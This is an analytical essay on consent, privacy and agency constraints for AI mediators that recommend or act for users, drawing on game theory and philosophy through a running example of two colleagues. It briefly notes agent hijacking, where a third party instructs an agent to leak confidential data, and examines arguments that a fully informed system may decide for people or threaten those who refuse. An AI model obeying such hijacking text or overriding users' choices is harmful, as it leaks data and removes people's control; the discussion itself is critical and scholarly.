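# Consent, privacy and agency constraints on AI systems that recommend or act for users

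## What is a mediator that knows its participants, and what could it do for them?

A mediator is a system that stands between people and can recommend actions to them, warn them or act for them. Matchmakers, estate agents and family solicitors did this work long before software did, and they are all told things in confidence by more than one side. Dating and recruitment services now propose matches automatically, and since late 2024 companies have marketed AI agents, programs that take a goal from a user and carry out the steps towards it, such as searching, booking and paying. The field has no agreed definition of an AI agent, so *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", alongside several others.

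Anyone whose information or choices the mediator handles is a participant, even if they don't use it. For example, a man mentioned in a friend's messages is a participant when the friend's assistant handles those messages, though he may never have heard of the assistant. A mediator is useful because it has information about several people at once and can detect things that none of them could, but this also causes most of the problems with it.

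Game theorists use the word "mediator" more narrowly. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define it as a reliable entity that may ask people for the right to play on their behalf but cannot force anyone to grant it. In ordinary life, a mediator's powers are broader and less clearly defined. It can recommend a choice, warn someone of a danger, often by passing on a fact about somebody else, or act by making a choice in someone's name.

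### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben work at the same firm. Each has been privately wondering whether to start a company with the other, but neither has mentioned it because a refusal would be awkward and word might reach their manager. A system they both use has information showing that each is interested, and that Ben has debts he has told nobody about.

The mediator could suggest to both Ana and Ben that they talk. Even this mild suggestion will probably make Ana wonder why it picked Ben. If she knows that the mediator proposes a partnership only when both sides want one, she can infer from the suggestion that Ben is interested. If weeks passed without a suggestion, she could infer that he was not. The mediator could make these inferences less certain by proposing some conversations at random, but a few of those would be pointless and embarrassing.

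The mediator could warn Ana, either by telling her that Ben owes money or, more tactfully, by suggesting that she ask about his finances before signing anything. The tactful warning protects Ben very little, because the reason for it is easy to guess. But saying nothing harms Ana, who may be about to put her savings and several years into a company without knowing something she would certainly want to know.

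Or it could write to Ben in Ana's name and propose the company. If it knows her well enough, it will match her tone and pick the evening when Ben is most likely to say yes. Ana might be delighted, but Ben would now know something she had been free to keep to herself, and she couldn't take it back. Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* that under European law an agent's click binds the user only within the authority the user gave, except where the other party could rely on the appearance of authority. So Ana would probably owe Ben nothing, though the message would still have changed things between them.

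### Consent, privacy and agency

Consent is a person's free and informed permission for someone else to do something they would otherwise have no right to do. It always covers only certain acts, purposes, recipients and times. An opt-in, which gives the mediator the right to choose on a participant's behalf, is an especially far-reaching form of consent. Predicted consent is different because it is a forecast that the person would agree if asked, and people disagree about whether it can ever replace asking.

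According to the theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the context in which the person shared it. For example, Ben's bank is allowed to know about his debts, but his colleague isn't. Many people can therefore know a lot about a person without violating their privacy, as long as those norms allow it.

Agency is a person's capacity to form aims, choose among real options, and revise or refuse what others choose for them. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) divides it into seven capacities that an agent can have to different degrees, including having goals, deciding, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A person can lose some parts of agency and keep the rest. For example, someone who leaves all the planning to an assistant may still make every decision, and someone whose assistant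 has quietly narrowed their options may still plan and decide among those that remain.

These are easy to run together, because a bad mediator usually offends against all of them. The case pulls them apart.

A participant can consent to a disclosure and still be exposed by it. Suppose Ben, when he signs up, reads and sincerely agrees to a clause that lets the system introduce him to possible business partners and give them information relevant to the venture. Months later, Ana receives an introduction that mentions his debts. The clause may have been too vague to cover debts, but even if it had named them and Ben had agreed, a colleague he sees every morning would still learn about them. Ben can also be exposed by someone else's consent. If Ana lets the system read her correspondence, it also reads what Ben wrote to her. Researchers call this interdependent privacy.

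Now suppose the system tells no one anything about either of them. It does put them on the same project, find them neighbouring seats on the train to a conference, and move articles about first-time founders up Ana's feed. By spring they have a company, and each believes the idea was their own. No information leaked, but they lost the opportunity to refuse, because no one ever put a proposal to them.

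Consent can also be the only thing missing. For example, without asking Ben, the system might read the letters from his bank, work out what his debts would mean for a young company, then delete the result and do nothing further. Some would count the reading itself as a breach of privacy and others would not.

A request for one person's consent can reveal another person's secret, so asking first, the natural remedy, does not solve the problem. If the system asks Ben whether it may tell Ana about his debts, Ben learns that Ana has some reason to want to know. Agency and privacy can also conflict directly. Warning Ana would serve her agency by leaving her better placed to choose, but it would reduce Ben's privacy.

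### Why assume full knowledge?

Full knowledge is the idealising assumption that the mediator knows every participant's relevant preferences, beliefs, circumstances and likely responses. No existing system comes close to this, but the assumption is useful because most complaints about automated advice are about error. Ben might not be interested, for example, or he might have paid off the debts last month. Such objections are serious, but they weaken as systems improve, and an argument that rests on them alone becomes a dispute about how accurate the system's predictions are. Assuming full knowledge sets that dispute aside and shows whether any other objection remains. If none does, people should simply do what a sufficiently accurate mediator tells them. Any objection that does remain cannot be answered by making the system more accurate.

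The obvious candidate is an objection about standing, or whether the decision is the system's to make at all. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) adopts the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who may exercise a power, how they must exercise it, and for what ends. A magistrate's skill at setting bail conditions, for example, does not explain why she may set them and someone else may not. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that writers on automated decisions keep offering accuracy, expertise or efficiency as though these established a right to decide. Estlund's *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* makes the parallel point about politics, that even if some people know better what should be done, it remains open who should rule. In the case of the two colleagues, the system may be right that they would do well together and may still lack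 the standing to send the letter.

A respectable opposing view is AI Preemptionism, described in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025). It holds that a person who faces a reliably superior AI authority should replace their own reasons with its verdict, because mixing in their own weaker judgement only makes them more likely to be wrong. This argument is strongest when the system has full knowledge, but it is about what to believe. Concluding that the system should also decide what to do requires a further premise. Ana could accept the system's entire assessment of Ben and still hold that writing to him is up to her.

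The same gap exists when only one person is involved. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which deals with AI systems meant to help people flourish, notes that a system's assessment of someone's long-term good could conflict with what that person says they want, and asks who has the standing to define flourishing. A system with full knowledge would be right in any factual dispute about what will happen to Ana, but that wouldn't settle who has the standing to define flourishing for her.

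The assumption is less simple than it looks, because Ana may not have made up her mind. She might say yes over dinner and no on a Monday morning. Then she has no settled answer for the system to know, only different answers to different ways of asking. If the system knows all of them, its choice of when to ask also determines which one she gives. Knowing how people will respond helps a system avoid mistakes, but it is also one of the most effective ways to steer them. This knowledge doesn't imply good will, since a swindler could have it too, so the ideal mediator needs separate assumptions about its conduct. Monderer and Tennenholtz include one in their definition by requiring that what the mediator does with people's messages be fixed in advance.

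### What the ideal leaves out

Real systems make mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the language models inside most current agents produce false statements that look correct, and that errors cascade when an agent takes many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete fifty steps without an error only about 60% of the time, if its errors are independent. A system that misjudges Ben's interest and writes to him embarrasses two people, even if the message is fluent.

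Real systems also have owners. Rida warns that agents sold as empowering consumers can instead narrow their choices through default nudges, closed pathways and dependence on a single interface. If the supplier of Ana's assistant earns a fee whenever a user registers a company, the assistant's recommendation of the partnership is less reliable than it seems, and Ana may have no way to find out about the fee.

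The outcome also affects outsiders whose interests no one modelled: Ben's creditors, the employer who loses two staff, and the colleagues who pick up their work. An outsider may not know that a machine is involved. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public documentation for 30 widely used agents. For 21 of them, they found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that the agent is AI. Ben could answer the message from "Ana" in good faith without suspecting that a machine was involved.

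The remaining omission is attackers. Mitchell and colleagues describe hijacking, in which a malicious third party instructs someone else's agent to hand over confidential information. Vulnerabilities of this kind have already turned up in commercial products. Full knowledge makes hijacking more harmful, because a successful attacker gets more from a mediator that knows more about its participants.

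### Degrees of delegation

People can usually delegate part of a task and do the rest themselves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user. The last column applies these levels to Ana's approach to Ben.

| Level | User's role | Control the user must have | What happens with Ana and Ben |
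|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Does the planning; invokes or approves each action | Ana decides to write and asks for help with the wording |
| 2 | Collaborator | Can take over the work at any point; sees progress | Ana and the system draft the approach together |
| 3 | Consultant | Can give detailed feedback and request changes | The system plans the approach and asks Ana what terms she wants |
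| 4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions; can set when the agent must ask | The system prepares everything and Ana clicks "send" |
| 5 | Observer | Has an emergency off switch | The system writes to Ben and Ana can read the log |

Mitchell and colleagues offer another scale, which ranks agents by how much of a program's course the model controls. At the top are systems that write and run their own code, which they think nobody should build. Rida distinguishes four degrees of delegation by the legal safeguards each needs. Feng and colleagues' scale is the most useful for questions of consent because it describes what the person can still do. It also treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can be at a low level if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, so a mediator with full knowledge could still operate at level 1.

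Feng and colleagues give a reason for going to level 5: sometimes a user's intervention makes the result worse, for instance when the material is too complicated for the user to follow. If the mediator had full knowledge, that reason would apply nearly everywhere, because Ana's corrections could only introduce errors. Anyone who still wants her to press "send" must have a reason other than quality. Her click must also reflect a real decision. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers lose interest and start to rubber-stamp, and then level 4 differs from level 5 only in requiring a click.

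A single product can operate at several levels of the scale. Staufer and colleagues, whose survey closed at the end of 2025, placed chat assistants mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5, while ChatGPT Agent alone ranged from 2 to 4. They note that when one chat window covers everything from answering questions to acting on websites, users may not foresee which requests will have real-world consequences. Users seem to sense this, since Lassiter and Bent report a study by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to type a prompt because they were unsure how far the agent would go with it. Someone that unsure is probably not consenting to a particular degree of delegation.

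A larger gap for our purposes is that the scale leaves out Ben. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and every control in the table belongs to that person. Ana could keep her assistant at level 1, approve each step carefully, and ask it in passing whether there is anything she ought to know about Ben, and he would have no control over the answer.

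## What can an ideal mediator achieve if people are free to refuse it?

Game theorists have worked out in some detail what a well-meaning mediator with full knowledge could achieve if people were free to refuse it. The answer depends on which powers the mediator has and on what happens to people who turn it down.

A game here consists of players, the moves available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. Payoffs measure everything a player cares about, not only money. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves in which no player could do better by changing only their own move.

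### A mediator that only recommends

Suppose Ana and Ben founded a company together, and each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to insist on running it or to yield. They share control if both yield, and the company collapses if both insist. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben yields | Ben insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ana insists** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

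Economists call this game Chicken. It has two obvious equilibria, where one founder insists and the other yields. In a third, each founder yields two-thirds of the time and gets an average payoff of 4.67, and the company collapses one time in nine.

In 1974 the economist Robert Aumann described how a mediator could improve on this. The mediator picks one of the outcomes (6,6), (7,2) and (2,7) with equal probability, then privately tells each founder which move to make. Both founders know these odds, but neither sees the other's recommendation.

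If the mediator tells Ana to yield, it is equally likely to have told Ben to yield or to insist. She expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 if she obeys and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 if she insists, so she obeys. If it tells her to insist, she can infer that Ben will yield, so she gets 7 by obeying and only 6 by yielding. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so neither has a reason to disobey, and each averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5.

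This scheme meets the obedience condition: each participant, knowing only their own recommendation, does best by following it. Write p(a, b) for the probability that the mediator recommends move a to Ana and move b to Ben, and u(a, b) for Ana's payoff. Then for every a that it might recommend to her, and every alternative a′,

Σ p(a, b) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(a, b) · u(a′, b),

where both sums run over Ben's possible recommendations. A lottery over outcomes that passes this test for every player is a correlated equilibrium.

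The condition limits how much good the mediator can do. The outcome (6,6) has the highest total, but a mediator that always recommended it would fail, because a founder told to yield would know that the other was yielding too, and would insist instead. The mediator can raise the probability of (6,6) to one half and split the rest evenly between the other two outcomes, which gives each founder 5.25 on average. If the probability of (6,6) were any higher, a founder told to yield would do better by insisting.

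The scheme fails if the mediator tells each founder both recommendations. Whenever the lottery picked (6,6), Ana would learn that Ben was about to yield, and she would insist in order to get 7 instead of 6. Ben would reason the same way, and if both insisted they would get nothing. When a mediator announces its recommendations publicly, people follow them only if the recommended moves form an equilibrium of the original game. The founders' average payoff then cannot exceed 4.67, which they could have reached without a mediator.

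So the recommender works by withholding information. It doesn't have to lie, because both founders know the odds and know it is keeping something back. But if Ana asks what it told Ben, it must refuse to say, even though she is its user and the answer would help her. Some information leaks anyway, because a founder told to insist can deduce the other's recommendation exactly. Joint differential privacy is one way to limit such leaks.

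People don't always follow a mediator's recommendations. In the Chicken experiment reported in *Correlated equilibria, good and bad*, players received private recommendations drawn with publicly announced probabilities. They typically followed them only if the recommendations formed a correlated equilibrium with higher payoffs than the available Nash equilibria. Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) compared public and private recommendations in another version of Chicken. Both schemes had the same expected payoffs, but how often people followed the recommendations varied significantly between and within the schemes. The obedience condition seems to be necessary but not sufficient for people to follow recommendations.

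A recommender can also work without full knowledge if people are willing to tell it what it doesn't know. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) studies games with many players who each know only their own circumstances. The paper's "weak" mediator asks players to report these circumstances and then suggests a move to each player. Players may decline to take part, misreport, or use the suggestion for another purpose. The mediator can still bring about outcomes that would be equilibria if everyone knew everyone else's circumstances.

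### A mediator that plays for those who opt in

In some situations, no recommender can get people to cooperate. Suppose each founder now has to decide whether to bring their best clients into the company (cooperate) or keep them for private work (defect). If both cooperate, they get 4 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one cooperates, that founder gets 0 and the other gets 6. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each founder does better by defecting whatever the other does, so advice to cooperate can never meet the obedience condition.

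A mediator that can act does better, even if it must ask permission first. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, work through this game with exactly these payoffs. Their mediator offers both players a contract. If both opt in, it cooperates for both. If only one opts in, it defects on that player's behalf. The contract gives each founder a third option:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects | Ben opts in |
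|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| **Ana defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Ana opts in** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

Ana never does worse by opting in than by defecting, and if Ben opts in too, she gets 4 instead of 1. Opting in also beats cooperating on her own, whatever Ben does. The mediator provides a promise that neither founder could credibly make alone, to cooperate if and only if the other does. It does this without fining anyone or removing any options.

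The result is also stable if the two of them act together, because no combination of moves gives both more than 4. In a strong mediated equilibrium, everyone opts in and no group of any size can make all its members better off by leaving. Few ordinary games have an outcome this stable. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) credits Monderer and Tennenholtz with showing that several classes of mediator can guarantee such an outcome.

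*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) summarises two further results. The first is that symmetric games, where the players are interchangeable, always have a mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. The second is that a "minimal" mediator, which needs only a yes or no from each participant, can support any mediated equilibrium that a more elaborate mediator supports by collecting detailed messages. This makes sense if the mediator already knows the payoffs, because then it only needs people's permission.

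A mediator may still observe people who refuse it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it needs to know only who has opted in. But Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz study a very strong kind of stability, in which opting in is best for every group whatever everyone else does, and they argue that the Prisoner's Dilemma is more or less the only game where so little information is enough to achieve it. In other games, the mediator must see every player's choice, including the choices of those who refused it. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz picture it on a router that carries all the players' messages. *Routing Mediators*, an earlier paper of theirs, uses mediators of this type to reach fair and efficient outcomes in a whole class of games.

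The method fails when the people who refuse are powerful enough. Peleg and Procaccia (2020), in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, give the example of an election in which five voters choose among four candidates and the candidate with the most votes wins. If everyone votes honestly, candidate a wins with two votes, although the other three voters rank a last. Those three can agree to vote for b, whom they all prefer to a. A mediator acting for the remaining two voters cannot stop b from winning, because b already has three of the five votes.

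A mediator can also promise to pay people. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* describes another result of Monderer and Tennenholtz, about a mediator that can make such promises but can neither play nor advise. It can turn any existing equilibrium in definite moves into one where each player's move is best whatever the others do, and it never has to pay. In Chicken, suppose the mediator wants Ana to insist and Ben to yield. It promises Ana 3 if both insist and Ben 2 if both yield. Insisting is then Ana's best move whatever Ben does, and yielding is Ben's best move whatever Ana does. They end up at (7,2), and the mediator owes nothing. But promises that never have to be paid only work for outcomes that were already equilibria, so they would not have brought about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

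### The Pareto mediator

In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) doubt that mediators that punish people for refusing them would work in practice. They imagine a platform for booking restaurants. If one person won't let the platform choose for them, a punishing mediator sends everyone else to the restaurant that person chose. The restaurant is then too full for most people to get a table, including those who let the platform choose.

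Their alternative asks each person what move they would make on their own and whether they opt in. It first calculates what each person who opted in would have received if everyone had made the moves they submitted. It then searches for moves on behalf of those people that give them the highest total payoff without leaving any of them with less than they would have received. An improvement that makes nobody worse off is called a Pareto improvement, hence the name.

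In the founders' Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose Ana and Ben both submit "defect" and opt in. They would have received 1 each, so the mediator cooperates for both and they get 4 each. If Ben doesn't opt in, the mediator leaves Ana's move alone, because it intervenes only when at least two people opt in. Ana therefore risks nothing by opting in. But if Ana submits "cooperate", Ben submits "defect" and both opt in, Ana would get 0 and Ben 6 without intervention. Any change would leave Ben with less, so the mediator changes nothing and Ana gets 0. The submitted move therefore serves as a bargaining position, and in this game players do better by submitting "defect".

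McAleer and colleagues prove that with two players, opting in to the mediator is never worse than making the same move alone. They also prove that, among equilibria in which neither player randomizes, any where both opt in has a total payoff at least as high as any in the original game. The first guarantee fails with three or more players, because one player may gain by staying out and benefiting from what the mediator does for the others.

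The mediator's promise to leave nobody worse off covers only those who opted in, not people who declined or have never heard of the mediator. If Ana and Ben both opt in, the rule allows the mediator to find them an arrangement whose gains come at the expense of Ben's creditors.

The rule also assumes that the mediator knows everyone's payoffs, because otherwise it cannot tell what would leave someone worse off. McAleer and colleagues tested this assumption by simulating diners choosing among 300 restaurants. The mediator's estimates of their tastes came from a recommender system built from Yelp reviews. When the estimates were exactly right, the Pareto mediator did almost as well as a central planner that assigned everyone a table. When private tastes that the system couldn't see outweighed the estimates, the total payoff with the Pareto mediator was still higher than with no mediator. It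 was also much higher than with the planner, which often sent people to restaurants they didn't want to go to. The simulated diners had learned not to delegate to the Pareto mediator, so their freedom to refuse protected them from its errors.

In another simulation, two learning programs shared a river, and apples kept growing only if one of them cleaned it. The programs learned always to delegate to the Pareto mediator and never to the punishing one. When one program tried delegating to the punishing mediator, the other usually had not, and the punishment hurt both. This is good evidence that retaliation harms participants while they are still learning how a mediator works. It is weaker evidence about people, because they can read a mediator's terms before agreeing to them.

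### Agreeing in advance or refusing at the last moment

Ana might agree to the mediator's plan before she knows her part in it, or she might keep the right to refuse after seeing it. If no one would gain by opting out before seeing their part, the plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) treats this as the natural model of delegating to a mediator that cannot punish anyone for opting out. If Ana opts out, the mediator keeps playing for Ben exactly as it would have, and she must pick a move without knowing what the lottery chose.

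In Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma the timing makes no difference. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show that the two requirements coincide whenever each player has only two moves, because someone who wants to disobey one recommendation might as well always make the other move. With three moves they can come apart:

| | Ben: left | Ben: centre | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
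| **Ana: middle** | 1, 4 | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana: bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 5 |

Without a mediator, Ana never plays "bottom", because "top" always gives her more. Once Ben realises this, "left" is always best for him, and they end up at (3,3). A mediator could instead pick one of the three diagonal outcomes at random, each with probability one third. Each player would then expect (3 + 5 + 2)/3, or 3.33. If Ana declines in advance, her best move against Ben's three equally likely moves is "top", which gives her an average of (3 + 1 + 4)/3, or 2.67. So she agrees, and by similar arithmetic Ben does too.

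The plan fails if either player can back out after hearing the mediator's instruction. When the mediator tells Ana to play "bottom", she knows that Ben is playing "right", so she can get 4 instead of 2 by switching to "top". Ben also gains by switching when the mediator tells him to play "centre". The game's only correlated equilibrium gives each of them 3, so being able to refuse late lowers each player's average payoff by a third of a point.

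Some bargains are possible only if everyone accepts the bad outcomes along with the good, which is an argument for letting an agent act without asking again. On the scale that Feng and colleagues use, an approver sees each proposed action and can refuse any that is bad for her, whereas an observer has handed over the decision and can therefore take part in these bargains. But the argument depends on the observer having understood the possible outcomes and their odds when she agreed, and few people who accept a service's terms could state those odds.

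Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg also consider an intermediary that can punish a player who refuses by directing all the others to hurt that player as much as possible. This threat lets it sustain any plan that gives each player at least what they could guarantee for themselves against hostile opponents. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and this intermediary can sustain them all.

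In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator that doesn't respond to refusal can sustain only mutual defection, because if it kept cooperating for Ana after Ben refused, Ben would get 6 by refusing and only 4 by joining. The contract described earlier works because the mediator defects for Ana when Ben stays out. But the same response can support a much less fair plan. If the mediator picks (4,4) a quarter of the time and (6,0) the rest, Ana averages 5.5 and Ben averages 1. Ben can guarantee himself 1 by defecting, so he has no reason to refuse, even though Ana gets all the benefit.

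Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's main theorems identify the games in which none of this power makes any difference. With cartels and pricing platforms in mind, they ask when a regulator can be sure that delegation won't change the outcome. They show that a punishing intermediary can sustain only one outcome if and only if the game, after rescaling each player's payoffs, is what they call an enforcement game. In an enforcement game, everyone gets 0 at one particular combination of moves, and the payoffs at every other combination add up to less than 0. Each player can also guarantee at least 0 by playing their part of that combination. Any plan that departs from it must therefore leave somebody below 0, and that person will refuse to delegate.

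They illustrate this with two drivers who can each pay a £10 fee or park illegally in one of ten places. An inspector who finds both parked illegally fines only the first one found. The fine would have to exceed £100 to make paying the better choice whatever the other driver does, since a driver can cut the risk of being fined to one in ten by parking just beyond the other. But a fine of £21 is enough to prevent any joint plan to park illegally. The two would lose £21 between them instead of the £20 they would pay in fees, so at least one would be better off paying and would not join the plan.

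A similar theorem covers more games when the mediator cannot punish. A game has a single coarse correlated equilibrium, in definite moves, if and only if it becomes an enforcement game after a further adjustment, which adds to each player's payoff an amount that depends only on what the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition but not the stricter one for mediators that can punish. So a regulator could rely on the game itself to prevent Ana and Ben from colluding if their mediator couldn't respond to refusals, but not if it could.

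### A planner who needs no permission

The most powerful mediator knows what everyone wants and chooses the outcome without asking them. In the restaurant simulation, the planner failed because it misjudged people's tastes. Full knowledge would remove that objection, but another would remain.

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), by the economist Amartya Sen, gives an example about a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either a prude reads it, a lewd man reads it, or nobody does. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than leave it to the lewd man. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because the thought amuses him. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

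Suppose the planner accepts two modest principles. The Pareto principle requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the planner ranks it higher. The liberal principle requires that each man has the final say on at least one matter that is his own business. The prude settles whether he reads the book or nobody does, and the lewd man settles whether he reads it or nobody does. Then:

- The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so "nobody" ranks above "the prude".
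- The lewd man would rather read it than have nobody read it, so "the lewd man" ranks above "nobody".
- Both would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so "the prude" ranks above "the lewd man".

The rankings form a cycle, so whatever the planner picks, another option ranks higher under one of its principles. Sen proved that no rule can satisfy both principles for every possible set of preferences. The planner in the example already knows everyone's preferences perfectly, so learning more about the two men would not help.

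Sen concluded that the Pareto principle should sometimes give way. Both men would rather have the prude read the book than have the lewd man read it, but largely out of interest in each other's lives, and preferences like that may deserve less weight. Sen later suggested that someone who respects other people's rights might have a preference about their private affairs but not want it to count.

Allan Gibbard, in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974), made rights waivable instead. If the prude insists on not reading the book, the lewd man will exercise his own right and read it, which the prude likes even less than reading it himself. Gibbard's rule therefore treats the prude as having waived his right, and the prude reads the book. This restores consistency, but the prude's consent is only predicted, since the planner infers the waiver from his preferences and he never actually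 gives it.

Other critics thought that Sen had misdescribed rights. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people exercise their rights first, which fixes some facts about the world, and social choice is limited to what remains. Rights therefore don't determine how society ranks outcomes. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura formalized this idea in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992) using game forms. A game form, as Peleg and Procaccia define it in their work on voting, lists each player's moves and the outcome of every combination, without including preferences. It shows what a person can bring about whatever the others do. On this account, the prude has his right if he can leave the book closed, regardless of where anyone ranks the result.

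If each man has his own copy, and both reading is the prude's worst outcome and the lewd man's best, the paradox becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the other does, the prude does better by not reading and the lewd man does better by reading. So the lewd man reads alone, though both would prefer the prude to read alone. A mediator that both men can refuse could solve this with a contract under which, if both opt in, the prude reads and the lewd man doesn't. The mediator would need their permission to bring about this outcome, which the planner couldn't choose consistently without it.

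Sen objected that someone would have to enforce the contract by checking that the prude was really reading, and he thought such supervision a strange way to protect liberty. He also held that liberty includes more than control. A doctor who gives an unconscious patient the treatment the patient would have chosen respects the patient's liberty in a way that no list of the patient's moves would show.

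Rights over one's own moves still suit the problem of mediators well. They clearly explain why a planner with full knowledge may not simply choose for Ana, because writing to Ben is one of her moves, not the planner's. But they protect her less well against a mediator that influences her choices. After the system put Ana and Ben on the same project and seated them together on the train, each of them made every later move without interference. If rights covered only those moves, the system would have done nothing wrong.

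### Opting in under threat

Opting in can be a participant's best move and still be coerced, because the mediator's designer decides what happens to those who refuse. An equilibrium in which people opt in shows only that they do better by joining than by refusing.

Suppose the mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma can make one more move for a founder who has opted in: telling the other founder's old employer that he took its clients. This would leave Ben with −5 and Ana, whose own reputation would suffer, with −1. Under the contract, the mediator will make this move if Ana opts in and Ben does not, and will pick (6,0) every time if both opt in. Ben compares 0 with −5 and opts in. His choice is rational, nobody has deceived him, and he was free to refuse in the sense that game theorists use, but he would have had 1 without the mediator.

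The threat works even though carrying it out would hurt Ana too. Peleg and Procaccia describe an election with three voters and five candidates in which one voter can gain by misreporting his preferences. A mediator deters him by committing the other two voters in advance. If he misreports, they elect the candidate all three rank last. Peleg and Procaccia call this pressing the red button. People might not go through with such a threat, but a mediator that follows a preset rule will, so its threats are unusually credible.

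Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) distinguishes threats from offers. Roughly, a proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves someone worse off than they would have been in the normal course of events, and an offer if it doesn't. By this test the original contract is an offer, because a founder who refuses it gets 1, the same as with no mediator. The contract with the extra move is a threat, and the punishing restaurant platform also makes threats. The Pareto mediator makes only offers, at least with two players.

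The test is harder to apply once a mediator is well established. If nearly all of the company's potential clients now find suppliers through it, Ben could lose most of his business by refusing, even though the mediator never retaliates against anyone. Whether he is worse off than normal depends on whether "normal" means the market before the mediator arrived or the market as it is now. A full account of valid consent has to include a choice between these baselines, which cannot be made from payoffs.

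Nobody could detect the coercion from sign-up figures either. Under both contracts everyone opts in and the mediator never has to punish anybody, so its records of sign-ups and punishments would be identical. To tell the contracts apart, someone would have to read the clause on what happens to people who refuse.

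## Does knowing more than a person give a system the right to decide for them?

Game theorists take as given which moves belong to which player. They can show what follows if Ana keeps the decision whether to write to Ben or hands it over, but not why it should be hers if a mediator would decide better. People often defer to those who know more. Patients take the dose their doctor prescribes, and climbers turn back when their guide tells them to. If greater knowledge justifies this deference, a mediator with full knowledge has a stronger claim to obedience than any doctor or guide.

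### The service argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known theory that supports such a claim. He calls it the service conception, because it makes authority legitimate only when it serves the people under it. Its central idea is the normal justification thesis: the normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that the person would follow the reasons that already apply to her better by accepting their directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Applied to the mediator, the argument is:

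1. Some reasons apply to Ana whatever anyone tells her, such as reasons to protect her savings and to make use of her talents.
2. If she would follow those reasons better by treating someone's directives as binding than by using her own judgement, they have authority over her in that matter.
3. A mediator with full knowledge would weigh her reasons more accurately than she can.
4. So the mediator has authority over Ana in that matter, and she has a duty to do as it directs.

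"Binding" here means that a directive gives its subject a reason to act as directed and a second reason not to act on opposing considerations. Kirby (2017) explains legitimate commands this way in *The Service Conception*. If the mediator directs Ana to stay out of business with Ben, she should not weigh its opinion against her liking for him. The directive replaces that weighing, as a court's verdict replaces the parties' arguments. AI Preemptionism applies the same requirement to beliefs, and the second premise extends it to actions.

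Consent matters very little in this theory. According to Kirby, Raz allows consent to legitimize an authority that only just fails the other tests, but consent generally cannot make an unjustified authority legitimate. An authority that passes the tests doesn't need it. If the argument succeeds, Ana's opt-in is close to a formality.

### The full-information argument

A second argument starts from what is good for a person. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) summarises Peter Railton's view that something is good for a person if a fully rational and fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to desire it. Norlin (1995), reviewing a critique of such accounts, calls the informed version the "Ideal Advisor". The adviser's wishes are for the actual person, so a fully informed Ana would want the actual Ana to hire an accountant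 even though she would have no use for one herself.

1. What is good for Ana is what a fully informed and rational Ana would want the actual Ana to want.
2. A mediator with full knowledge knows what that informed Ana would want.
3. So the mediator knows what is good for Ana.
4. Whoever knows what is good for a person may choose it for her.
5. So the mediator may choose for Ana.

Only the first premise comes from Railton. The fourth is an addition, but without it no conclusion follows about what the mediator may do.

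This is the stronger of the two arguments because it avoids the objection that a machine would be imposing its own idea of a good life. The standard is Ana's, and the mediator only works out what it implies. The argument also applies to Ben. A fully informed Ben might want Ana to hear about his debts early, because he would know that a partnership that began with a secret would end badly. The mediator could then reveal the debts and claim to be carrying out the wishes he would have if he were fully informed.

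### What is left of Mill's defence

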